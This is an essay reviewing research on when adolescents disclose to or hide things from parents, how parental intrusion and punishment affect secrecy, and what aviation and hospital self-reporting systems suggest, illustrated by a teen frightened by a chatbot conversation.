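Adolescents also care whether their parents are entitled to ask a question. *Social domain theory*, which describes how people reason about different kinds of social rules, predicts that adolescents will accept more parental authority in some areas than in others. *Moral* issues, such as stealing, concern harm to others and fairness. *Conventional* issues, such as table manners, concern agreed ways of behaving. *Prudential* issues, such as drinking or taking drugs, concern a person's own safety and health. Adolescents generally accept that parents have a say in all three, but they expect to decide *personal* issues for themselves, such as whom to be friends with and what to keep private.

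Many disputes are about *multifaceted* issues, which belong to more than one domain. *What do mothers want to know about teens' activities?* (Smetana and Rote, 2014) lists spending time with friends the parents dislike, sexual intimacy, and watching violent or sexually explicit films as examples. Parents tend to see a safety problem or a broken convention, while teenagers tend to see a personal choice. As teenagers get older, they regard more issues as personal, and parents usually take longer to agree.

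Smetana and Rote asked 169 American mothers, most of them white and middle-class, how much they wanted to know about 17 activities of their 15- and 16-year-olds. On a scale from 1 to 5, the mothers averaged 4.7 for risky activities, 4.1 for multifaceted ones and 3.4 for personal ones. The personal activities included which websites the teenagers visited and what they chatted about or posted on MySpace or Facebook. The mothers therefore wanted to know quite a lot even about matters that the theory assigns to the teenager. When asked whether there was anything they never wanted to know, 64% of their answers amounted to "no".

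Chan, Brown and Von Bank (2015), in *Adolescent Disclosure of Information about Peers*, asked 249 American adolescents what their parents had a right to know about their friends and what they told their parents. The two were strongly related, with standardized coefficients of around 0.8. The adolescents told their parents more about what they did with friends than about the details of particular friendships.

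A figure of 0.8 is remarkably high for this field, probably partly because both questionnaires covered the same topics. Staying silent may also shape the beliefs. A boy who doesn't tell his parents that his friends cheat on tests can easily decide afterwards that it is none of their business. Chan and colleagues tested a model in which disclosure shapes beliefs, and it fitted the data about as well as their own. Baudat and colleagues describe somewhat stronger evidence from Keijsers and Laird, who followed adolescents over time. Among those who more readily accepted their parents' authority, parents' questions predicted less secrecy later.

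Adolescents who accept a parent's authority may still not talk. Smetana and Rote note that teenagers disclose little about risky behavior, although they mostly agree that parents should have a say in it. They keep quiet about risks because they fear disapproval, and about personal matters because they think these are private. A son may accept that his father is entitled to ask about drinking and still fear the consequences of answering.

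### Three conversations with a chatbot

None of these studies asked about chatbots, so applying the theory to them is guesswork, though it may help a parent choose a question.

A girl who asks a chatbot to explain photosynthesis for homework may reasonably think that how she studies is up to her. If it writes her essay, she is breaking a school rule, which is a conventional issue, and presenting someone else's work as her own, which is a moral one. She would probably accept that her parents can ask about that, even if she would rather they didn't. Asking whether she "used ChatGPT" covers both cases, so she may take an innocent question as an accusation of cheating.

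A romantic role-play is harder to classify. Smetana and Rote treated having a crush as personal, but dating and sexually explicit films as multifaceted, and a role-play can resemble all three. A mother may worry about sexual content, or about her son getting attached to a character designed to keep him talking. He may see it as a story he is writing in private, and find questions about the plot humiliating. She might do better to ask about what worries her, such as whether he is losing sleep over it.

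Talk of self-harm is prudential, and few adolescents would say that their parents have no right to ask about their safety. But Nora's conversation began with her friends dropping her from a group chat, which is a personal matter. It gradually became a safety issue over two hours, and she may not have noticed when. She may also fear losing her phone if she answers honestly. Her father can ask whether she has had thoughts of hurting herself without insisting on hearing everything she wrote about her friends. If he demands the whole conversation, she may protect her privacy by denying that anything is wrong.

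### How much can a question do?

Adolescents answered Kapetanovic and colleagues' questionnaire on a three-point scale from "never" to "often/always". If the scores for a girl's parents rise by a full point on each of the five questions about asking, the study's model predicts that a year later her answers to the five questions about disclosure will rise by about 0.7 points in total, which is less than one step on one question.

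This effect is small for such a large change in how parents behave, but it remains after a year. A father who asks at breakfast mostly cares about what he will hear that morning, so the diary study by Baudat and colleagues is more relevant to him. In that study, adolescents told their mothers more when the mothers asked more, but they also kept more secrets from them.

Most of these studies used questions about school and free time. *Facilitators and Barriers of Adolescent Self‐Disclosure Across Different Confidants* (2026) comes closer to Nora's situation. The researchers asked 12 adolescents whom they told about distressing things and what made it easier, and also interviewed 23 parents. It helped when somebody started a conversation, when they were already spending time together, and when the relationship was warm. Twelve adolescents are too few to show how often this works, but their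 answers suggest that asking can matter even when the subject is painful.

Asking is most likely to help when the young person thinks the subject is the parent's business, doesn't expect guilt or punishment for an honest answer, and can answer in her own way. Selçuk and colleagues describe focus groups in Croatia in which adolescents saw open questions, such as how their day at school had been, as a sign of interest and an offer of help. A parent can also ask an open question without knowing what happened. Nora's father can't ask about the chatbot if he doesn't know she uses one, but he can ask why she looks so tired and give her time to answer.

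## Does intruding on privacy make people hide more?

Nora's father may not want to wait for an answer at breakfast. He could read the chat on her phone while she is in the shower and learn about Tuesday night within minutes. But if she noticed, she might start deleting her chats, and by the summer he might know less than if he had left the phone alone.

Some young people expect intrusion to make them hide more. The Nuffield Foundation's *The Monitored Generation* quotes one who thinks that if parents are spying, "you're not gonna want to talk to them about anything serious". Another did nothing online that would upset the family, but still thought it would be weird to show them. These opinions don't show what teenagers do when a parent actually intrudes, and research on that has produced conflicting results.

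### Information as property

The communication scholar Sandra Petronio developed *Communication Privacy Management theory* to explain how people decide what to reveal. According to the theory, people treat private information as something they own and set rules about who may have it. Nora might tell her best friend about the chatbot but not her brother, who repeats things. She might tell her father as long as he doesn't tell her grandmother. Anyone she tells becomes a co-owner of the information, and she expects that person to follow her rules or negotiate new ones with her.

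If someone breaks the rules or takes the information without asking, the owner will try to regain control. According to the theory, as Dietvorst and colleagues summarize it, people can do this through confrontation or subversion. Nora could shout at her father to stay out of her phone, or she could say nothing and change the passcode.

The shouting is probably better for both of them, because he at least learns what she minds. *Mind Your Own Business!* (2009), a study of privacy and family conflict, suggests that conflict is useful because it shows that parents and children expect different things and gives the young person a direct way to deal with an intrusion.

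Parents may not realize they have broken a rule. In the same study, Hawk, Keijsers and colleagues point out that parents often assume information about a child belongs to them, or to parent and child jointly. Nora's father pays for the phone and is responsible for her safety, so reading her messages may seem as normal to him as reading her school report, though to Nora it may feel more like eavesdropping.

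The theory implies that intrusion should increase secrecy, but also that secrecy should then reduce intrusion. Once Nora has changed her passcode, her father can't read her chats as easily. A one-time survey of families would pick up a mixture of the two effects, which could partly cancel out.

### What feels like an intrusion

Hawk, Hale and colleagues (2008) surveyed 307 Dutch adolescents twice for *Adolescents' perceptions of privacy invasion in reaction to parental solicitation and control*. Parents' questions predicted a stronger sense of intrusion later. Parental control also predicted this among adolescents who got on well with their parents, particularly boys.

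Control caused more resentment in happy families than in unhappy ones, perhaps because a boy who is used to his parents' trust takes a new rule about reporting his whereabouts as a sign that he has lost it, while a boy who already gets on badly with his parents expects nothing better. Whatever the reason, parents can't be sure of avoiding resentment by being open about their monitoring. *Privacy Invasion and Communication Theories* (2024), a handbook chapter, likewise concludes that adolescents can feel their privacy is invaded by rules and open questioning as well as by secret snooping.

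Researchers usually measure whether adolescents feel intruded upon, not what their parents actually do. Dietvorst and colleagues asked adolescents whether their parents were always nosing into their business, had to know everything about them, and butted into their private matters. None of the three questions is about whether a parent has read anything. A father who secretly reads his daughter's chats every night could therefore get a lower intrusion score than one who asks clumsy questions at dinner. The findings apply to adolescents who feel intruded upon, and tell parents little about surveillance that nobody discovers.

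### Parents who pry and know less

The best-known evidence that intrusion backfires comes from *I still haven't found what I'm looking for* (2013), in which Hawk, Keijsers and colleagues followed 497 Dutch adolescents, aged about 13 at the start, and both their parents over three years. When the adolescents reported more intrusion, their mothers and fathers both reported knowing less about them a year later.

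In this study, the adolescents rated the intrusion and the parents rated their own knowledge, so the link can't come from one person's mood affecting both answers.

Secrecy partly explained the result for mothers. Adolescents who felt intruded upon became more secretive, and mothers of more secretive adolescents knew less. The mothers' impression that their children were hiding things accounted for part of this link. In the American study of adolescents with diabetes, however, mothers whose children kept secrets felt just as well informed as other mothers. Both findings could hold if secrecy lowers a mother's estimate of her own knowledge mainly when she suspects it. Some of the drop in "knowledge" may then be a drop in confidence, and a mother who realizes she is missing something is arguably better off than one who doesn't.

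Secrecy did not explain why fathers knew less. Only the results for mothers support the idea that prying makes children more secretive and that parents know less as a result. Fathers may get more of their information from mothers, so what a child hides from them directly may matter less, but this is a guess.

### Why the same answers can point both ways

The reversal that Dietvorst and colleagues found in their Dutch survey challenges this account. Their conventional cross-lagged model gave the familiar result that adolescents who felt more intruded upon were slightly more secretive three months later (standardized coefficient 0.11). The effect was tiny, with one extra point on the four-point intrusion scale predicting less than a tenth of a point more on the five-point secrecy scale. Secrecy also predicted slightly more intrusion (0.08).

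In their within-person model, secrecy predicted less intrusion instead. The conventional model takes earlier intrusion into account, but the invented numbers below show why that isn't enough to deal with the fact that some parents are always more intrusive than others. Four teenagers each rate secrecy and intrusion from 0 to 10, and all report the same amount of intrusion in October.

| Teenager (invented) | Usual score for both secrecy and intrusion | Intrusion in October | Secrecy in October | Intrusion in January |
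|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Mia | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Sem | 7 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Tom | 7 | 5 | 8 | 6 |

The conventional model compares teenagers who reported equal intrusion in October, without including anyone's usual score, and checks whether the more secretive ones report more intrusion in January. Sem and Tom were more secretive than Eva and Mia, and they report more intrusion in January. Across all four, each extra point of secrecy goes with 0.6 points more intrusion.

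But secrecy didn't cause that. October was unusually quiet for Sem and Tom and unusually bad for Eva and Mia, and by January all four had moved back toward their usual scores. High secrecy in October only helped identify the two whose parents are generally intrusive.

The newer model compares each teenager with their own usual score. Tom and Mia were each one point more secretive than usual in October, and in January they reported one point less intrusion than usual. Eva and Sem were each one point less secretive than usual, and later reported one point more intrusion than usual. So the within-person relationship is negative for all four, although the conventional model finds a positive one.

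In the real data, adolescents who scored one point above their usual level on secrecy scored about half a point below their usual level on intrusion three months later. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.9 points. A full point is a large increase for this group, whose average secrecy score was about 1.6 out of 5.

The estimate for the opposite path, from intrusion to later secrecy, was also negative but not statistically significant (p = 0.064). The researchers had predicted that intrusion would increase secrecy, but the confidence interval runs from −0.34 to +0.01, so any increase is probably very small.

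The study therefore supports the idea that hiding reduces perceived intrusion, but not the idea that intrusion provokes hiding. Dietvorst and colleagues view this fairly positively, since secrecy may help adolescents become more independent. It is less reassuring for an overseer. If Nora deletes her chats and her father relaxes because her phone looks fine, she will feel less intruded upon but won't be any safer.

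Dietvorst and colleagues cite a study of psychological control that found a similar reversal. Families with more psychological control had more negative emotions, but within families, negative emotions predicted less control afterwards.

There are reasons not to rely heavily on the Dutch result, though. Only 183 of the 244 adolescents answered each of the later surveys. The questions about whether parents are "always" nosing or have to know "everything" seem better suited to measuring an adolescent's general view of a parent than a temporary change in the parent's behavior. About 40% of the variation in the answers came from the same adolescents answering differently at different times, but this includes random variation in how people fill in questionnaires. And the link between changes in intrusion and secrecy at the same survey was strongly negative in January (−0.59) but about zero in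 April (0.05). If a steady process in these families produced the negative result, it is odd that it disappeared in three months.

### Chinese adolescents and daily diaries

*Perceptions of Parental Privacy Invasion and Information Management among Chinese Adolescents* (Peng, Hawk and Wang, 2023) used the same kind of within-person model and got the opposite result. The study surveyed 289 Chinese adolescents, aged 13 or 14 on average, every six months for a year. When adolescents felt that their parents intruded more than usual, they later disclosed less and kept more secrets than usual. Neither disclosure nor secrecy predicted later changes in how intrusive they felt their parents were.

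This supports the 2013 study's claim that intrusion leads to secrecy, and it does so without mixing different families together. Outdated statistics therefore can't explain the contradiction with Dietvorst and colleagues.

*Privacy Invasion and Communication Theories* suggests that cultural differences might explain why findings in this field conflict. But Chinese adolescents reacted more defensively to intrusion than Dutch adolescents, the opposite of what we would expect if they were especially deferential to their parents. Peng and colleagues conclude that this stereotype may not fit contemporary Chinese youth. They also found that felt intrusion and secrecy rose and fell together more strongly among urban adolescents than rural ones (0.16 against 0.08), so "Chinese culture" may be too broad a category.

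Timing doesn't easily explain the difference either. Dietvorst and colleagues warned that an effect like this might be positive in the short run and negative in the long run. But their negative result came from a three-month interval, shorter than the Chinese study's six months.

Diary studies look at much shorter periods. Omnicuris, a medical education site for doctors, summarizes one that Gao and colleagues published in 2026. For about a month, 146 Chinese adolescents reported on their day, producing more than 2,800 daily observations. On days when they felt their mothers intruded more than usual, they kept more secrets. The link was weaker among those who placed more value on helping their family.

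The summary describes the secrecy as a response to the intrusion, but a same-day link can't establish that, since secrecy may also make parents suspicious enough to intrude.

Gao and colleagues also found a link in which the order of events is clearer. When adolescents disclosed more than usual, they felt their mothers intruded more the next day. Perhaps the mothers were following up on what they had heard. The Swedish finding that parents ask more questions after their children disclose more could reflect the same process over a longer period. The next-day link also fits the Dutch result, since parents who react to what they hear will intrude more on a child who talks and less on a child who hides.

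Talking may also have a benefit. *Associations between youth disclosure, concealment, and autonomy in daily life* (2026) followed 179 adolescents, about 15 years old, for 21 days. After days when they had disclosed more than usual, they felt more autonomous. The researchers found no sign that this depended on how intrusive the mother generally was. They didn't test whether intrusion causes secrecy, so the study doesn't support either side of that dispute. But it is some evidence that being open can be worthwhile even when the mother is intrusive.

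### An experiment with promises of privacy

None of these studies controlled how much anyone intruded. Researchers can't easily assign parents at random to read their children's diaries, but they can test what happens when an adult promises not to pass information on.

*Confidentiality in health care* (1993) reports a survey of high school students. Among those with a regular source of care, 86% would see their regular doctor about a physical illness, but only 57% would go there with questions about pregnancy, AIDS or substance abuse that they wanted to keep private.

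Ford and colleagues ran a randomized trial, *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997), with 562 students at three suburban public high schools in California. Each student listened to one of three recordings of a visit to a doctor. The doctor promised unconditional confidentiality in one, promised conditional confidentiality in another, and didn't mention confidentiality in the third. The students then filled in an anonymous questionnaire about how they would behave with that doctor.

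Of the students who heard no promise, 39% were willing to discuss sensitive matters such as sexuality, drugs and mental health, compared with 46.5% of those who heard either kind of promise. The promises had a larger effect on willingness to seek care in the future, which rose from 53% to 67%.

Because the recordings were assigned at random, a warm relationship with parents or a cautious personality can't easily explain the difference. This is much better evidence of cause than any of the family surveys. But it only shows what students said they would do after hearing a tape, and telling a real doctor about a real problem is harder. Even with a promise, more than half of the students were unwilling to discuss sensitive matters, so the fear that a doctor will pass things on can't be the only obstacle.

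Of the students who heard the unconditional promise, 72% would return to the doctor, compared with 62% of those who heard the conditional one and 53% of those who heard no promise. A simple comparison of the last two groups can't quite rule out chance. But a responsible doctor can't promise to keep quiet about everything, and neither can a school counselor who hears about a suicide plan. Ford and colleagues called for research on how to explain the limits of confidentiality without putting young people off.

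The experiment supports one part of Petronio's theory, that people share more readily when they expect to control where the information goes next. It doesn't test what people do after a breach, because nobody in the study had their privacy violated. It also concerns doctors, who may promise not to tell a patient's parents. If a school nurse made Nora the same promise, Nora might tell her about the chatbot. Nora's father still wouldn't know, but the nurse could help.

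### How far is a causal claim justified?

The Chinese study is the best evidence that intrusion causes secrecy in families, because it compares adolescents with themselves and finds that the intrusion comes first. But as with any within-family result, something else could have changed at the same time. For example, a boy who takes up vaping has more to hide and also gives his mother a reason to search his room.

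In the Dutch study, the same method gave an estimate with the opposite sign. It is fair to criticize that study for its crude questionnaire and small sample, but the Chinese sample was only slightly larger, and it would be odd to apply these standards only to the study whose result is unwelcome.

Both results could also be correct. Frijns, Keijsers and Finkenauer, in *Keeping secrets from parents*, criticize researchers for assuming that the same process operates in every family and that long-term effects match short-term ones. The models in both studies estimate a single average effect. If intrusion makes some adolescents lock their phones and persuades others that hiding is useless, the average could be positive, negative or near zero, depending on who is in the sample. Nora's father could not tell from that average how she would react.

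So it is reasonable to believe that intrusion makes some young people hide more, and the confidentiality experiment makes this more plausible. But the evidence doesn't justify telling parents that intrusion generally has this effect, and it doesn't establish how large the effect is. The conventional model's estimate of 0.11 is small even before allowing for the flaw in that model.

Nora's father should therefore be cautious about letting the risk of making her more secretive decide whether he reads her phone. If he has good reason to think she is in danger tonight, the possibility that she might hide more next year, perhaps only slightly more, is a poor reason not to read it. If he is only curious, he has little to gain from reading it, and she has a claim to some privacy whether or not she would respond by hiding more.

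## How do punishment and leniency change the decision to report?

Suppose Nora's father leaves her phone alone, and on Wednesday evening she tells him about the chatbot anyway. His reaction may affect whether she tells him next time.

### How parents react

Tilton-Weaver and Marshall write in their review of the field that angry reactions from parents do not seem to help. In one of the Swedish studies they cite, researchers surveyed 982 young people three times to test whether parents' reactions to what they hear change how young people feel about their parents, and whether those feelings then affect how much young people tell or hide.

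Young people whose parents reacted badly came to feel more controlled by them and less connected to them, which predicted more secrecy and less disclosure. Good reactions made young people feel more connected, and they later disclosed more. Feelings of being overcontrolled grew more among older adolescents than younger ones. The links also varied with psychopathic traits such as callousness, so the same bad reaction probably doesn't affect every teenager equally.

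As in other questionnaire studies, a girl's feelings about her mother may affect all her answers. The study also predates the statistical models that isolate changes within families.

The focus groups in Croatia, in which adolescents welcomed open questions, show more clearly what counts as a bad reaction. The researchers asked 32 pupils aged 13 and 14 at a school in Zagreb to recall times when they had told their parents something and times when they had decided not to. The pupils complained most often about anger and yelling. Many also mentioned losing privileges, and one boy imitated his parents inviting him to tell them everything, "so I can ground you".

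Pupils were often put off confiding in their parents by things not usually considered punishment, such as lectures, teasing, interruptions, and parents checking whether their story was true. Some had stopped confiding in their mothers because the mothers told their fathers. One pupil found shouting easier to bear than a mother who sulked and wouldn't speak.

The pupils also used small signs to predict how a parent would react. One girl had wanted to tell her mother about a boyfriend, until her mother remarked that another girl was too young to have one. Another pupil kept putting off sharing bad news because their mother came home from work tired and irritable.

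But the pupils didn't expect parents to approve of everything. One gave the example of a mother who said something was wrong but she understood the curiosity behind it. Others wanted parents to disagree calmly and then help put things right. This suggests that a parent can disapprove without frightening a child into silence, though the evidence is only the opinions of 32 pupils talking in front of their peers.

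In *Parent Affective Responses to Observed Adolescent Disclosures*, Disla, Main and colleagues (2022) filmed 66 American adolescents with type 1 diabetes, each talking with a parent for ten minutes about something they often argued over, such as remembering to check blood sugar. Working from the recordings rather than anyone's memory, they marked each moment when the adolescent revealed a feeling or something the parent wouldn't automatically have known. They also rated the parent's emotions and measured how long the adolescent took to disclose something else.

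When a parent was one point angrier than usual on a seven-point scale, adolescents took about 14% longer to disclose again. The average gap between disclosures was eight seconds, so the delay was about one second. Adolescents also took 24% longer, or about two seconds, after a parent showed more positive emotion than usual, such as humor or affection.

Disla and colleagues suggest that a parent who laughs may seem not to take the problem seriously, which was also the complaint about teasing in Zagreb. In an earlier study by the same group, adolescents disclosed again sooner when their mothers showed interest and validated their feelings, but later when the mothers responded with humor and affection. The delay may also occur because a parent who is joking is talking, so the adolescent has to wait for a turn.

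The study's analysis left out gaps of more than 30 seconds, so it did not count cases where a boy said nothing more about himself after his mother snapped at him. The one-second figure may therefore understate the effect of anger.

### What young people expect

*Parental Listening When Adolescents Self-Disclose* (Weinstein, Huo and Itzchakov, 2021) tested cause and effect more directly, with a randomized experiment on 1,001 British adolescents aged 13 to 16. Each adolescent watched one of four videos of a teenager talking to a parent, and imagined being that teenager. The teenager either admitted to having vaped or felt left out by friends who vaped, and the parent either listened attentively throughout or sometimes seemed distracted.

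Adolescents who saw the attentive parent expected to feel better afterwards and were more willing to disclose in future. This was true for both the admission of vaping and the hurt feelings. They also expected to feel closer to their parents and freer to be themselves, which partly explained the results.

Like the students who heard a doctor promise confidentiality, these adolescents only imagined the conversation. The experiment also varied attention rather than punishment, so it supports the idea that a parent's response to an admission matters but doesn't show how much a punishment such as losing a phone for a week would matter.

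People may also expect worse reactions than they would actually get. In experiments that researchers describe in Scientific American, people were more likely to keep a secret if they expected harsh judgment. In the last experiment, more participants chose to reveal the information when the researchers told them that others would probably not judge them very severely.

Nora's father might therefore encourage her to talk just by telling her beforehand how he would react. He can't rely much on his own opinion of how approachable he is. Hare, Marston and Allen (2011), in *Maternal Acceptance and Adolescents' Emotional Communication*, followed 184 American adolescents for three years. Those who felt accepted by their mothers in early adolescence shared their emotions more later on, both in their own reports and in conversations that researchers observed. The mothers' ratings of their own acceptance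 did not improve the prediction of how much the adolescents would share.

### A simple model of the decision

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose Nora weighs five things:

- *h* is the help she expects if she reports what happened.
- *s* is the penalty she expects after reporting.
- *v* is the privacy she loses by reporting.
- *q* is the chance that her father finds out if she stays silent.
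- *f* is the penalty if he finds out that way.

If she stays silent, she faces the penalty *f* with probability *q*, an expected loss of *qf*. If she reports, she gains help worth *h* but loses *s* and *v*. She therefore reports when *h* + *qf* is greater than *s* + *v*.

In all three situations below, the help is worth 4 to her and the penalty if her father finds out is 6.

| Situation | For reporting: *h* + *qf* | Against reporting: *s* + *v* | Nora's choice |
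|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh reaction, little monitoring (*s* = 5, *q* = 0.1, *v* = 2) | 4 + 0.6 = 4.6 | 5 + 2 = 7 | Silence |
| Mild reaction, little monitoring (*s* = 1, *q* = 0.1, *v* = 2) | 4 + 0.6 = 4.6 | 1 + 2 = 3 | Report |
| Harsh reaction, more monitoring (*s* = 5, *q* = 0.5, *v* = 4) | 4 + 3 = 7 | 5 + 4 = 9 | Silence |

In the first situation, Nora would like help, but not enough to face her father's reaction, so she doesn't tell him. In the second, he reacts less harshly and nothing else changes, and she tells him. In the third, he is as harsh as in the first but monitors her much more closely. The greater risk of discovery adds 2.4 to the case for telling him, but she also loses more privacy, which subtracts 2. She still doesn't tell him, although he now has a 50% chance of finding out for himself.

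The third result assumes that the more Nora's father monitors her, the more privacy she loses by telling him. This is plausible if a father who watches closely also responds to any admission by demanding the whole chat log. Without the extra loss of privacy, the two sides would be equal at 7. If he were nearly certain to find out anyway, Nora would tell him despite the loss, but he would have little need for her to do so.

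The model leaves out a good deal, including what happens if her father finds out for himself. He may help her anyway, which makes silence less harmful to her, but she will also lose some privacy, which makes it more harmful. More importantly, Nora doesn't know the true values and has to rely on what she expects. If she believes her father is harsh, he belongs in the first row of the table, even if he would react mildly.

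Help matters as much as the penalty. *Facilitators and Barriers of Adolescent Self‐Disclosure Across Different Confidants* cites a survey of about 188,000 Dutch adolescents, of whom 81% would turn to a parent when they had difficulties, 20% to a trusted adult at school, and 8% to a professional. Adolescents favored parents even though parents can ground them and counselors can't, so fear of punishment doesn't decide everything. Presumably they also expect more help from their parents, or know them better.

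### Reduced penalties in law enforcement

Economists have studied a similar problem in law enforcement. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to a standard model in which the authorities catch only some offenders. Environmental and safety regulators often use self-reporting.

Suppose a factory that spills chemicals into a river has a one in ten chance of getting caught, and the fine is $60,000. An unreported spill then costs the factory $6,000 in fines on average. If the regulator charges the same $60,000 to factories that report their own spills, a manager who wants to keep fines low won't report one.

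Now suppose the regulator charges factories that report only $5,900. A manager who has just had a spill will prefer paying that to risking the full fine. The lower penalty preserves nearly all of the deterrence, because a manager deciding whether to replace a leaking valve still faces a cost of about $6,000 if there is a spill. Charging the full fine to factories that reported had added no deterrence, because no factory reported under that rule.

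Kaplow and Shavell identify two advantages of self-reporting. The authorities save money because they don't have to detect offenders who report themselves, and offenders face a certain penalty rather than an uncertain one. In the example, the regulator would also learn of every spill rather than one in ten, and could start cleaning up sooner.

The discount for reporting has to be very large when the chance of getting caught is small. If the regulator took a third off the fine, managers who reported would still pay $40,000, while staying silent would cost them $6,000 on average. A father who promises to be "a bit less angry" if Nora owns up may also be offering too little.

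He has an advantage over the regulator because he can offer help. In the first two rows of the table, Nora will report as long as the penalty for reporting is below 2.6, which is the value of the help (4) plus the average loss from staying silent (0.6) minus the loss of privacy (2). Without the help, she would stay silent even if the penalty were zero, because she would lose 2 in privacy to avoid an average loss of 0.6.

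### When the reporter is the person harmed

The law enforcement model is about how to stop people from harming others. A chatbot frightened Nora, and she has harmed nobody. There may be nothing to deter, in which case a penalty for telling her father has no benefit to outweigh its harm.

Her case would be more complicated if she had used the chatbot after her father had forbidden it. He may have had good reasons for the rule, but a penalty for breaking it would make her less likely to ask for help after getting hurt.

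In the model, the penalty *s* includes everything bad that the reporter expects to follow from telling, even if the overseer doesn't mean it as a penalty. If her father blocks the app to protect her, for example, she may experience it as a punishment for talking. The same could happen when a company closes the account of someone who reports a dangerous exchange, or when an employee loses a manager's respect by admitting to using AI.

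Another difference is that a regulator can publish a schedule of reduced fines and apply it, while Nora's father may still get angry after promising not to. He can more easily promise not to take the phone, because he controls whether he does. If he breaks that promise once, she will have good reason to ignore the next one.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

Aviation authorities have tried to solve this problem for decades. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the TWA crew.

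The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting program the next year. It soon concluded that the program would work better if another organization received the reports, because the FAA also punished pilots. Since 1976, under the *Aviation Safety Reporting System*, the reports have gone to NASA, which cannot fine pilots or suspend their licenses.

NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares what it has learned. The FAA's own regulations also forbid it to use a report to punish the person who sent it. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it can still put the violation on the pilot's record. But it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot sent the report within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the pilot has no other violation on record from the previous five years.

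The program's protections don't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports about them to the authorities. The waiver also doesn't apply if the violation shows that a pilot isn't competent to fly.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others have submitted more than two million reports, roughly 100,000 a year in recent years. In the model, *s* is close to zero, and *v* is small because the pilot gets little personal help. The pilot does get protection if the FAA finds out, so *qf* is still a reason to report.

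That incentive also makes the number of reports harder to interpret. A pilot who has strayed into restricted airspace and suspects that a controller noticed has a motive to send NASA a report, whether or not anyone can learn from it. Nobody knows what share of all mistakes the reports cover, or how many pilots would have reported without any protection.

Before 2001, Danish air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes risked punishment, and their service received about 15 reports a year. In 2001 a new law made the reports confidential and protected controllers who reported promptly, unless they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. The service received more than 900 reports in the first year under the new system.

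Controllers can't have started making sixty times as many mistakes, so the law almost certainly led them to report incidents they would previously have kept to themselves. It reduced the penalty for reporting, protected the reporter's privacy, and made reporting compulsory, allowing fines for controllers who stayed silent. According to the model, all three changes should increase reporting, but the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Controllers may also have started reporting smaller incidents than before.

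A rise in reports does not prove that flying became safer either, because reports improve safety only if somebody reads them and fixes the problems they describe.

### Harm that nobody reports in hospitals

Hospitals adopted incident reporting partly in imitation of aviation, and their experience shows that protecting reporters from punishment has limits. In 2012 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services estimated that hospitals' reporting systems captured only about 14% of the events that harmed patients on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people.

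The inspector general found that in about six out of ten cases of harm, staff had not thought of the event as something they should report. For example, a nurse may regard a known side effect of a drug as part of normal care, even when it seriously harms the patient. Promising her immunity will not make her report an event she doesn't recognize as an incident. Fear of blame may explain some of the missing reports, but it was not the main explanation the inspector general found.

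The model covers only people who already know there is something to report. Nora was frightened when she put the phone down, so she knows something went wrong. A teenager who found the same conversation comforting might tell her father nothing, however kind he is, because it would not occur to her that he should hear about it.

### Does protection excuse negligence?

One objection to leniency is that people should answer for what they do. If a nurse carelessly gives a patient ten times the prescribed dose, it seems unjust that reporting the error should protect her from punishment. The patient's family may care more about holding her accountable than about helping the hospital learn from its mistakes. Parents may feel similarly about rules. If Nora spends the night on an app that her father has forbidden, and he lets it pass because she owned up, she may conclude that she can do it again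 as long as she confesses.

A hospital can often learn about a nurse's careless mistake only if it agrees not to punish it. Without that protection, the nurse often goes unpunished anyway, because nobody finds out. The family then gets neither an explanation nor an apology, and the next patient is no safer.

Protection can also be narrower than the objection suggests. The Danish law excluded deliberate acts and gross negligence. The American program keeps the violation on the pilot's record even when it waives the penalty, and a pilot cannot count on a second waiver within five years of a recorded violation. A hospital can protect what a nurse writes in a report while leaving the patient free to complain or sue using other evidence. Similarly, Nora's father could promise that she won't lose her phone for telling him something frightening, without agreeing to let her keep breaking the rule.

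The reply is weaker when the overseer would probably have found out anyway. If the factory in the earlier example had a nine in ten chance of getting caught, a spill would cost it $54,000 on average. A regulator who then accepted $5,900 from any factory that confessed would lose most of the deterrence. Kaplow and Shavell's argument supports a reduced penalty that reflects the chance of getting caught, rather than no penalty. The American aviation program is more generous, because a pilot can earn the waiver by reporting a violation that a controller has already seen. The justification has to be that the reports prevent crashes, not that the waiver leaves deterrence intact.

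The objection also assumes that penalties and disapproval would otherwise improve behavior. In families this is uncertain, so a parent who lets an admission pass without a penalty may lose less than it seems. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall describe a Swedish study in which adolescents in the middle age group became more likely to make friends with a delinquent peer when their parents communicated disapproval. In the oldest group, disapproval weakened the influence of delinquent friends on adolescents who were already fairly delinquent, but was associated with a stronger influence on the others.

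Like a doctor, Nora's father can't promise to keep everything secret. If she says she is thinking of killing herself, he has to get help, but he can keep this from feeling like a betrayal by telling her in advance which secrets he wouldn't keep. Unlike pilots, who can look up the exclusions before they write to NASA, children usually have to guess which secrets their parents won't keep, or find out by confiding one.

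## Can monitoring protect people even when it reveals little?

Monitoring can protect people even when it reveals little, because the chance of being caught can change what they do. Suppose a boy turns down a beer because his mother waits up for him and might smell it on him. She learns nothing that night, but her habit of waiting up has kept him sober. Anyone who judges her monitoring by how much she learned will wrongly conclude that it failed.

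The strongest argument for monitoring is that it can protect people even when it reveals little. The finding that parents learn most of what they know from their children doesn't weaken this argument. *Theory for How Parental Monitoring Changes Youth Behavior* (Pelham and three colleagues, 2025) lists nine ways monitoring could change behavior. For example, parents who monitor may punish more misbehavior, or steer a teenager away from friends and media that encourage it. Teenagers may also behave better because they believe their parents would find out about misbehavior and punish it, even if the parents never find anything out.

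### Drinks that teenagers turned down

Pelham, Tapert and colleagues (2024) tested two of these explanations in *How Does Parental Monitoring Reduce Adolescent Substance Use?*, using a survey of 4,503 Americans aged 11 to 15. If monitoring works through actual punishment, parents who monitor more should be more likely to know when their child has used alcohol or drugs. If it works through deterrence, some teenagers should recall holding back from using them because of their parents.

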